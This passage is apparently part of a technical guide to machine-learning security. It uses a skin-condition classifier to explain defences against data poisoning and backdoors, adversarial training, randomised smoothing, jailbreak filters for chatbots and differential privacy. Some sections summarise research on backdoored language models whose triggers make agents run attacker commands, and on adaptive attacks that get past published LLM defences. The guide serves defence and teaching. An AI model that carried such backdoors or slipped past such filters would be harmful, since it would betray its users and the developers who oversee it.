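Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest comparing records with a clean reference set that represents all groups equally. They had not tested this, and they note that collecting enough minority records and keeping out poisons may be difficult.
- In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022), researchers remove a suspect set of records if doing so most improves both accuracy and fairness on clean validation data. This requires retraining for each candidate set, which would be very expensive for a large model.
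- *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) contains a simpler recommendation, to measure a filter's false alarms separately within each legitimate subgroup.

The company can easily follow the last recommendation if it knows which photographs show dark skin. Doing so would reveal whom the filter harms but would not repair the filter.

### Repairing a finished model

Developers who discover the poisoning only after training, or who bought the model, can try to remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their traffic sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning exploits this by running clean data through the network, deleting neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tuning the rest on clean data. The developer needs access to the parameters and a clean dataset that activates all the legitimate neurons. If the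 clean data has no images of dark skin, pruning could delete neurons the classifier needs for those images.

Fine-tuning alone is easier but less reliable, because clean data never contains the trigger and so does little to remove the model's response to it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their US detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. An attacker could also multiply the weights feeding the trigger neurons before handing over the model. Multiplying them by 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

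Results are mixed on whether clean fine-tuning removes poisoned behaviour from language models. The strongest backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and on 92.7% after two more. Souly and colleagues found that long clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one brand over another, and clean fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and those with 709 million or more kept under 15%. The brand bias had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning conversations may have counteracted it more directly, but the studies also used different models and training recipes.

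### Removing triggers from inputs

In deployment, the company can inspect each photograph before classifying it. STRIP blends the incoming image with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. A trigger tends to force the same label whatever else is in the picture, so an unusually steady prediction is suspicious. Februus finds the region that most influenced the prediction and removes it if it looks like a trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) includes both in its overview of backdoor defences.

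These methods work best when the trigger is a small patch that dominates the prediction. According to *CBPF*, STRIP does well against early backdoor attacks but misses some stealthier poisons and discards clean samples when used as a filter. Developers can cap the share of clean inputs that a detector flags, but the false-alarm rate for one group can still be much higher than the overall cap.

Some triggers are part of normal use, such as the file paths used by Hu and colleagues and the date used by Pallakonda and colleagues. Removing either from every input would make the agent less useful, and a developer would first have to know that it was a trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the agent's commands before they run. Checking outputs does not help the skin-condition company much, because the classifier may legitimately give the attacker's chosen diagnosis.

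### What is still missing

Developers lack a filter that can find a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus. Because so few can be enough to poison a model, Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Their most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update that mentions the trigger and the command together. The filter would also have to work across languages. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate less common languages, which have less text available.

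Guarantees are also limited. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* bounds the damage that poisons can do after outlier removal, but only in terms of a model's average loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Most other defences have only test results, which may not hold when the attacker changes the trigger, the choice of poisons or their number. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most research has used poisoning rates of 5% or lower, which is realistic for an outsider who can tamper with only a little of the data. A dishonest supplier can poison any share of the training set, so a company that buys a finished model may face an attack that the published tests did not cover.

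## Making a model withstand manipulated inputs

Cleaning the training data does not stop the customer who retouches a photograph to get a false diagnosis, because that customer attacks the finished classifier. Ordinary training gives little protection either. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% when they changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

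### Adversarial training

Adversarial training starts from a rule about what the attacker may do. For images, the usual rule lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most ε, often 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues express the aim of training as a minimum over the model's parameters of a maximum over the allowed changes:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the change, S for the set of allowed changes, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by finding parameters that keep the average of these losses low.

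Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, one training step typically works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and shift every colour value by a random amount within the limit of 8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. For each value, it shows whether raising or lowering it makes the model's answer worse.
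3. Move every value 2 levels in the worse direction, and pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat the previous two operations, usually for a total of ten rounds.
5. Update the model's parameters as in ordinary training, but on the altered images with their correct labels.

The method depends on how well its search finds damaging changes to an input. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly identical, which suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse change that gradients could find, though one could still exist.

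Shortcuts in this procedure can fail badly. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack learned to classify that attack's images but had no resistance to a multi-step attack. A network that was too small put every image in the same class. Researchers still work on one-step training because it takes much less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation.

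### TRADES and its trade-off weight

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under attack. Developers may want to choose how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up, but the objective above has no setting for that.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural errors are images that the model gets wrong even when nobody has altered them. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a small change pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

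min_f E[ L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max_{X′} L(f(X), f(X′)) ]

The first term compares the model's answer f(X) with the correct label Y. The second term compares the model's answers for X and X′, an altered version of X within the allowed limit. The weight 1/λ sets how strongly training penalises a difference between those answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights.

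| Weight 1/λ | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes at low weights. Increasing the weight from 3 to 5 lowered accuracy by about two points and raised robustness by one point.

A toy case shows why some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are points on a line that alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that learns the strips perfectly makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it into the next strip. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As the weight on robustness goes from very small to very large, TRADES moves from near the perfect classifier to near the constant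 one. Real photographs of different things are rarely this close together, so the example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict but doesn't show how large the conflict is for any real task.

The second term does not use the label, so the skin-condition company could use photographs without a doctor's diagnosis for that part of the training. This would help because diagnoses are expensive to collect.

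The best weight depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A weight of 3 gave 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy, while a weight of 6 lowered these to 93.1% and 70.7%. Developers also need to check that the robustness is real. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES can mask gradients under certain settings, which makes the attacker's search fail without removing the adversarial examples.

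### Current results and what they cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that researchers use to compare robust models. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on RobustBench's main lists with undefended models. The table gives the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

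| Benchmark | Limit per colour value | Best undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, and at least one published result is well above any result in it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet by training a one-billion-parameter model on more than a billion web images.

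Near the top of the leaderboards, models differ more in clean accuracy than in robustness. Wu and colleagues' best transformer had 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it had 82.5% and 44.1%. Its clean accuracy there was seven points higher than that of the leaderboard's top model, and its robust accuracy was less than one point lower, so a company would probably prefer the transformer.

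Robust models often use weaker network designs, which explains part of the gap in clean accuracy between them and the best undefended model. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same design, where a published figure existed. On average, the robust models lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The undefended figures come from different papers and training recipes, so small differences mean little, but the loss is plainly larger than the point or two a developer might expect.

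Better training methods explain only some of the progress since 2017. *Robust Alignment* (2026) collects results for one small network on CIFAR-10, where a method from 2020 reached 50.1% robust accuracy and one from 2025 reached 50.8%. The large gains came from bigger networks, longer training and much more data, most of it synthetic images from generative models.

Training this way takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step search makes each training step require nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 73.7% robust accuracy after training on 500 million images. From curves fitted to hundreds of training runs, they predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power.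 Getting close to that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

There are ways to spend less:

- Wang and colleagues first trained on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and cost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of robustness.
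- Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same training budget, a network less than a third of the size was about one point more robust. A smaller network also answers each query more cheaply.

### From benchmarks to real photographs

The predicted ceiling of 90% probably comes from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 try to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model. They judged that 727 were no longer recognisable as the labelled class, and some had become convincing images of something else. Average human accuracy would be 90.5%, assuming that people correctly classify every image that did not fool the model. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people are a very small sample, but the finding makes it doubtful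 that a limit on the change to each pixel is a good measure of whether two pictures look alike.

A limit of 8 levels describes retouching even less well. Someone who wants a false diagnosis can erase a mole, change the colour of the light or crop the picture, and none of these changes stays within that limit. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude rotations and deformations from their study. Bunzel warns that robustness to corrupted images or to a change in the kind of image may look quite different.

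Some protection carries over to other small changes. Wang and colleagues trained their model only against changes with a limit per colour value, then tested it against attacks that limit the overall size of the change in two other ways. It beat earlier models trained against the same kind of change by about 14 and 13 points. All three kinds of change are still faint noise, spread over an image or concentrated in parts of it. The evidence supports using these scores to compare training methods, but not to predict how often a retoucher will succeed.

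Robust accuracy also depends on the task. In Bunzel's data, the best robust accuracy falls from 75.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 44.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The robust accuracy of a classifier for skin photographs can't be known without testing it.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not rule out that a stronger search would find more inputs that fool the model. Randomised smoothing offers a proof, but of a narrower claim. The developer trains a classifier on images with random noise added. In deployment, the system adds fresh noise to each of many copies of an incoming image and returns the label the classifier chooses most often.

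Suppose an attacker changes the image slightly. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of copies that get each label can change only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the total length of the attacker's change is below

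R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An input change of length 0.64 lowers the top class's score by at most 0.64 / 0.5 = 1.28 standard deviations and raises the second class's score by at most the same amount, so the two scores could become equal at that distance.

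A radius of 0.64 is small for a large photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a brightness level. Moving every value by 4 levels, the ImageNet limit, is a change of length 6, more than nine times the radius. A change of length 0.64 can also move a single colour value by 163 levels, so the certificate covers strong changes to a few pixels.

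More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it hides detail and lowers the classifier's confidence. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of test images against changes of length up to 0.5. The system estimates the probabilities by sampling, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong even with the 100,000 noisy copies per image that they used. A valid certificate shows that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be incorrect.

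### Transforming and checking inputs in deployment

Retraining is not always possible, so researchers have also tried to remove the attacker's changes from incoming images. They compressed the images, reduced the number of colours, cropped and rescaled them, or used a generative model to move each image towards a typical one. Adversarial changes are fragile patterns, and the researchers hoped this processing would destroy them.

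Many of these defences worked against existing attacks but failed once attackers knew about them. Those attacks used the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels to search for images the model would misclassify. Compression and rounding have no useful gradient, and random cropping gives a different one each time, so the attacks missed such images even though they still existed. An attacker who knows the transformation can replace it with a smooth approximation, or average over its random choices, and search as before. Any transformation that keeps enough of a picture to classify it also lets some small changes through.

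Zhang and colleagues list five defences that relied on masked gradients. After attacks designed for these defences, their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%, 0%, 5%, 9% and 15%. The 9% was for PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean images.

Detectors reject images that look altered and leave the rest unchanged. They have the same weakness, because an attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors this way in 2017. Detectors also raise false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 photographs the company receives each day, the company has to turn away or examine 100 honest customers daily.

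### Filters for language models

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on filters, partly because the allowed changes to a sentence are harder to define precisely than those to an image. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either may be a list of rules or a second model trained to recognise prohibited content. Filters don't make the chatbot's own model less vulnerable, so Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a survey of twenty years of research on attacks and defences, class them as a safety measure for the whole system and use "robustness" only for the model. They also list certified robustness for language as an open research gap.

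How well a defence appears to work depends greatly on the attacks used to test it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested filters on the inputs and outputs of one of its Claude models with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share of successful prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24%. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences for language models, including filters, with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found success rates near zero.

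The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's filters were not among the 12 and a prepared set of prompts is an easier test than an opponent who adapts. A filter's real performance probably lies somewhere between the two results. One practical advantage of filters over adversarial training is that developers can update them within days of a new attack, without changing the main model.

### Choosing for the skin-condition classifier

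Before choosing a technique, the company should ask what a claimant who retouches photographs would do if retouching stopped working. If they can upload a photograph of somebody else's skin instead, an examination by a doctor before any payment will prevent the false claim, but no defence against altered images will.

Adversarial training is the best-tested protection against subtle changes to inputs, and an attacker without access to the model's parameters will probably succeed less often than benchmark figures suggest. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one of their TRADES networks, it classified 49.1% of images correctly if the attacker had full access, 70.1% if the attacker had prepared the images on a different adversarially trained network, and 87.6% if the attacker had prepared them on an ordinary network. If an attacker stole a copy of the defended classifier, the defender would probably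 lose much of this advantage.

The argument against adversarial training is that it makes the model less accurate for honest customers. If one photograph in 10,000 is retouched and adversarial training lowers accuracy by five percentage points, the company accepts about 500 extra wrong diagnoses per 10,000 photographs to prevent at most one. This makes sense only if attacks are common or a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Using TRADES with a low robustness weight is a compromise that gives up less accuracy but provides less robustness. The company also has to decide early, because adding adversarial training later means retraining the model, and because it can weaken some watermarks and make membership inference easier.

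Smoothing suits cases in which the company must show someone else that a diagnosis did not depend on tiny alterations. Because the method runs the model on many noisy copies of an image, the company could reserve it for disputed claims. It is less suitable for everyday use because its guarantee covers only a small radius and the noise obscures fine detail, such as skin texture, that may matter for the diagnosis.

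Checks on incoming photographs are the cheapest option and need no change to the model. They can catch careless retouchers, for example by finding traces of editing software in the file, but not anyone who knows how the checks work. The company can replace the checks when they stop working. If it later adds a chatbot to explain diagnoses, it will also need to filter the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and it should test those filters with people who are trying to get past them.

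## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

The insurer in the skin-condition company's threat model wants to know whether the company trained on an applicant's photograph, because most people in the training data had seen a doctor about their skin. Screening uploads and training on altered images do not prevent this kind of leak. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text word for word.

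### What ε means

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to the training method M. If D is the company's dataset and D′ is the same dataset without one photograph, then for any set O of possible models, M must be about as likely to produce a model in O from D as from D′. Each probability can be at most e^ε times the other, plus a small allowance δ.

Suppose the insurer initially sees a 1% chance that the photograph was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring δ, no attack on the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε.

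| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 96.8% | 99.97% |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These figures are upper bounds that hold even if the attacker already knows every other record. An insurer attacking a model with ε = 8 would probably learn much less than these maximums, but the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty, and at ε = 50 it rules out almost nothing.

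The allowance δ has to be very small, because a method that published one randomly chosen customer's record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to one divided by the number of customers. Developers therefore usually set δ well below that value.

The guarantee also depends on the unit of privacy, which is what D′ leaves out. If the unit is one photograph and a customer uploaded 30, then ε = 1 per photograph can add up to ε = 30 for that customer. The company can avoid this by treating all of a customer's photographs as one unit, but it then has to add more noise or use less data per person. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that assumptions such as the choice of unit deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

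### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes how training uses gradients. For example, if a developer trains a two-parameter model on a batch of four photographs and sets the clipping length to 1, each photograph can contribute a gradient no longer than 1.

| Photograph | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| C | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |
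| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each photograph. Ordinary training needs only their average, so this step takes extra memory and computation.
2. It shrinks every gradient longer than 1 to length 1 and keeps its direction. Photographs A and C lose most of their pull.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, which gives (2.4, 0.4).
4. It draws random noise with a standard deviation of, say, 1 for each parameter. If the draw is (−0.7, 0.5), the sum becomes (1.7, 0.9).
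5. It divides by the batch size to get (0.425, 0.225) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way.

Removing photograph A would change the clipped sum by a length of 1, to (1.8, −0.4), and noise of this size can hide that change. Without clipping, removing A would change the sum by a length of 5, and no fixed amount of noise could hide the effect of every possible photograph.

The program also tracks the total privacy loss, which grows with each training step because each step reveals a little about the training data. Drawing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss per step, because any one photograph is probably absent from a given batch. Libraries such as Opacus compute the running total, and the developer stops training when it reaches the chosen ε.

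### Later steps and repeated releases

Once the model exists, nothing anyone does with it can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the original data. Researchers call this property post-processing. The proof takes one line. Let g be any later operation, such as pruning the model, and let g⁻¹(O) be the set of models that g turns into a result in O. Then

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ O] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(O)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(O)] + δ

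and the right-hand side equals e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ O] + δ. The definition covers every set of models, so it covers this one.

The company can therefore compress the classifier, fine-tune it on public images or answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. The same limit applies to a copy stolen by a competitor and to attacks not yet invented. Because it covers future attacks, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, consider the guarantee well suited to published parameters, which nobody can withdraw. Fine-tuning on customers' photographs a second time does add to the privacy loss, because it uses the original data again, and so does an explanation method that shows users the most influential training examples.

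The information leaked by separate uses of the same data adds up. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), gives a simple example. One report gives the total pay of a company's six engineers as €550,000, and another gives the total for a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. With differential privacy, developers can bound the combined leak by adding the ε values. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1, and retraining a classifier every quarter at ε = 2 on largely the same photographs gives a combined ε of up to 8 in a year.

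### Adding the noise at another stage

Developers can add noise before training by making private synthetic data. For a table of patients, they might count how many fall into each combination of age band and diagnosis, add noise to every count, and draw invented patients from the noisy counts. With ε = 1, the noise is typically about one patient. That hardly changes a count of 412 but may turn a count of one into zero or three, so the synthetic data is least accurate for rare conditions. For photographs, developers would usually train an image generator with DP-SGD and sample from it. They can then train as many models as they like on the samples without weakening the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Synthetic data from an ordinary generator has no such guarantee, and the EDPB treats it, like an AI model, as something that may still allow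 inferences about a person.

Teacher ensembles add the noise between two rounds of training. In the best-known version, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), developers split the customers into, say, 100 groups and train one classifier, called a teacher, on each group's data. Each teacher then votes on the diagnosis for an unlabelled public photograph. One customer's data can change only one vote, so if 78 teachers vote for eczema and 15 for psoriasis, moderate noise on the counts hides that customer's influence and eczema still wins. A student model learns from the noisy winners, and the company releases only the student. The method needs suitable public photographs, and each teacher trains on only 1% of the data, which may be too little for rare conditions.

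Adding noise to a deployed classifier's answers leaves the classifier unchanged, but every answer uses the private data again. If each answer has a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 and the company handles 10,000 photographs a day, simple addition gives a total of ε = 1,000 after one day. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, but it is still too high for a service of this size. Output noise is better suited to a statistics office that answers a fixed list of questions. For a busy prediction service, private training is usually the better choice because the privacy loss occurs only once, during training.

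### What private training costs

DP-SGD lowered the accuracy of Duddu and colleagues' small image classifiers by four to six points. The clearest evidence for language models comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

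| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 and GPT-2 were trained without privacy protection. The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. The largest loss is in trivia, which is plausible because DP-SGD limits learning of facts that appear in only a few documents, much as it does for private details.

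Private training also needs very large batches, because averaging over more sequences shrinks the added noise. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. After averaging, the noise across the model's billion parameters had a total length of about 4% of the clipping length. With a batch of 1,000, the same added noise would have averaged to nearly 20 times the clipping length, far longer than the averaged gradient could ever be. The team shortened the text sequences to make such large batches feasible.

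Many developers save money by starting from an ordinary public model and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The skin-condition company could do this with a network already trained on everyday photographs. The guarantee would then cover its customers but not the people in the original training data, which Sinha and colleagues warn can create a false sense of security.

Private fine-tuning can also make a language model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on recent AI products that it could not have seen before. They asked each version to write articles on these topics and measured the share of its claims that the real article supported.

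| Version | AI products | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences are a few points, and the drop at ε = 16 on AI products was not clearly significant. On those topics, the model with ε = 8 was no better than the one not trained on the articles. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles at ε = 16. The researchers attribute the errors to the noise, which spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A private model learned a fact only after several exposures to it, but it retained knowledge from the earlier, non-private training.

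Perplexity, the usual utility measure, did not reveal the problem. On the science topics, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still made more false claims. Their formal privacy guarantee was also weak, since e^ε at ε = 16 is about nine million.

Private training may reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that some private techniques create or magnify bias. In DP-SGD, unusual photographs tend to have long gradients, so clipping shrinks those gradients most, and the added noise can hide a small group's contribution. The company should compare accuracy on dark skin with and without private training.

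### Choosing ε

NIST published the final guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise them, an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are reasonable. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and protection at the upper end is not always meaningful in practice. NIST offers these figures as loose starting points. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε.

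Experts disagree about anything above 1:

- In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), five experts considered values up to 4 common or ideal. One comment was that a value above 10 is "basically no privacy", yet one expert accepted up to 20 for data with many attributes.
- The US Census Bureau settled on 18.19 for published statistics, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). It then showed by experiment that a large ε can still protect against a particular attack.
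- *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) contains a harsher judgement, that organisations with loose settings call their data protected without checking what an attacker could learn.

Critics are right that customers can't judge a claim of "differentially private" training unless the company also states ε, δ and the unit of privacy. Training with a loose guarantee can still be useful, because clipping and noise weaken many attacks more than the guarantee requires. A company that relies on this extra protection should say that the evidence for it comes from tests.

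European law could make the choice more pressing, because data protection rules do not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's draft suggests comparing what someone can infer about a person from a result with what they could infer if the person's records had been absent, which is the comparison between D and D′. But the draft does not mention differential privacy or specify how small the difference must be.

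The skin-condition company could sensibly measure the accuracy it can achieve at ε = 1, then at 2 and 4, and raise ε only if patients would notice the gain in accuracy. It should run these trials on public photographs where possible, because choosing between models trained on customers' photographs adds to the privacy loss.

### Measuring what leaks in practice

Tests estimate how much a model reveals under a particular attack. To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near copies. Every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, had a detectable rate of such copying. The test covers only near-verbatim copying, so a model could pass it and still reveal a fact in other words.

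For a classifier, the easiest indicator of leakage to measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and on new data. A large gap suggests that the model has retained details of individual records. A small gap is reassuring but does not rule out leakage, because the gap is an average and the model can still expose the records of a few unusual patients.

Membership inference tests are more direct, but a failed attack may just have been weak. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that a test on 1,000 training records, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, reliably detects a leak only if it affects at least about seven people, even if the attack catches every exposed record. A formal guarantee gives an upper limit on the leak and a successful attack gives a lower limit, so a company with both knows the range within which the actual leak falls.

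### Cheaper measures without a guarantee

Removing duplicates from the training data probably gives the most protection for the effort. In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that language models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Models trained on deduplicated text were considerably harder to attack. However, a passage that appears only once can still leak, and exact matching misses the same story written in different words on several websites.

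Removing duplicates also strengthens differential privacy. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and its guarantee applies to each copy of a sequence separately. For seven copies together, ε could reach 14, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 million in the bound on how much their presence can change the probability of an output.

Redaction means deleting names, addresses and other identifying details. It stops a model from repeating the deleted text, but developers rarely find everything that identifies a person. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched "anonymous" medical records with public voter lists by sex, postcode and date of birth, and identified the governor of Massachusetts. The combination of those three details is unique for 87% of the US population, according to Near and Darais. Google's filters removed some personal information from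 the data for both Gemma 2 and VaultGemma, but only VaultGemma had no detectable memorisation. That suggests filtering alone is not enough, although it may well have reduced the harm.

The skin-condition company can delete the location data from each photograph's file and crop out faces and tattoos. This protects customers if someone steals the photographs. It does little against the insurer, which already has the applicant's picture and can crop it in the same way.

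Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This narrows the gap between its behaviour on training data and on other data, which membership inference exploits, and often improves accuracy. The company can also return labels without probabilities, which gives attackers less information, but some attacks succeed with labels alone.

Acting after release is harder. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, removing it exactly requires retraining at least part of the model. Faster approximate methods are difficult to verify, and Brännvall and colleagues note that removing some records can leave others more exposed.

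### Leaks that differential privacy does not cover

Differential privacy does not stop people from learning general facts and applying them to individuals. If the classifier shows that a certain rash usually means a certain disease, an insurer can use that knowledge against an applicant who never uploaded anything. The EDPB accepts such inferences. In one of its examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default and then uses that pattern to assess a new applicant.

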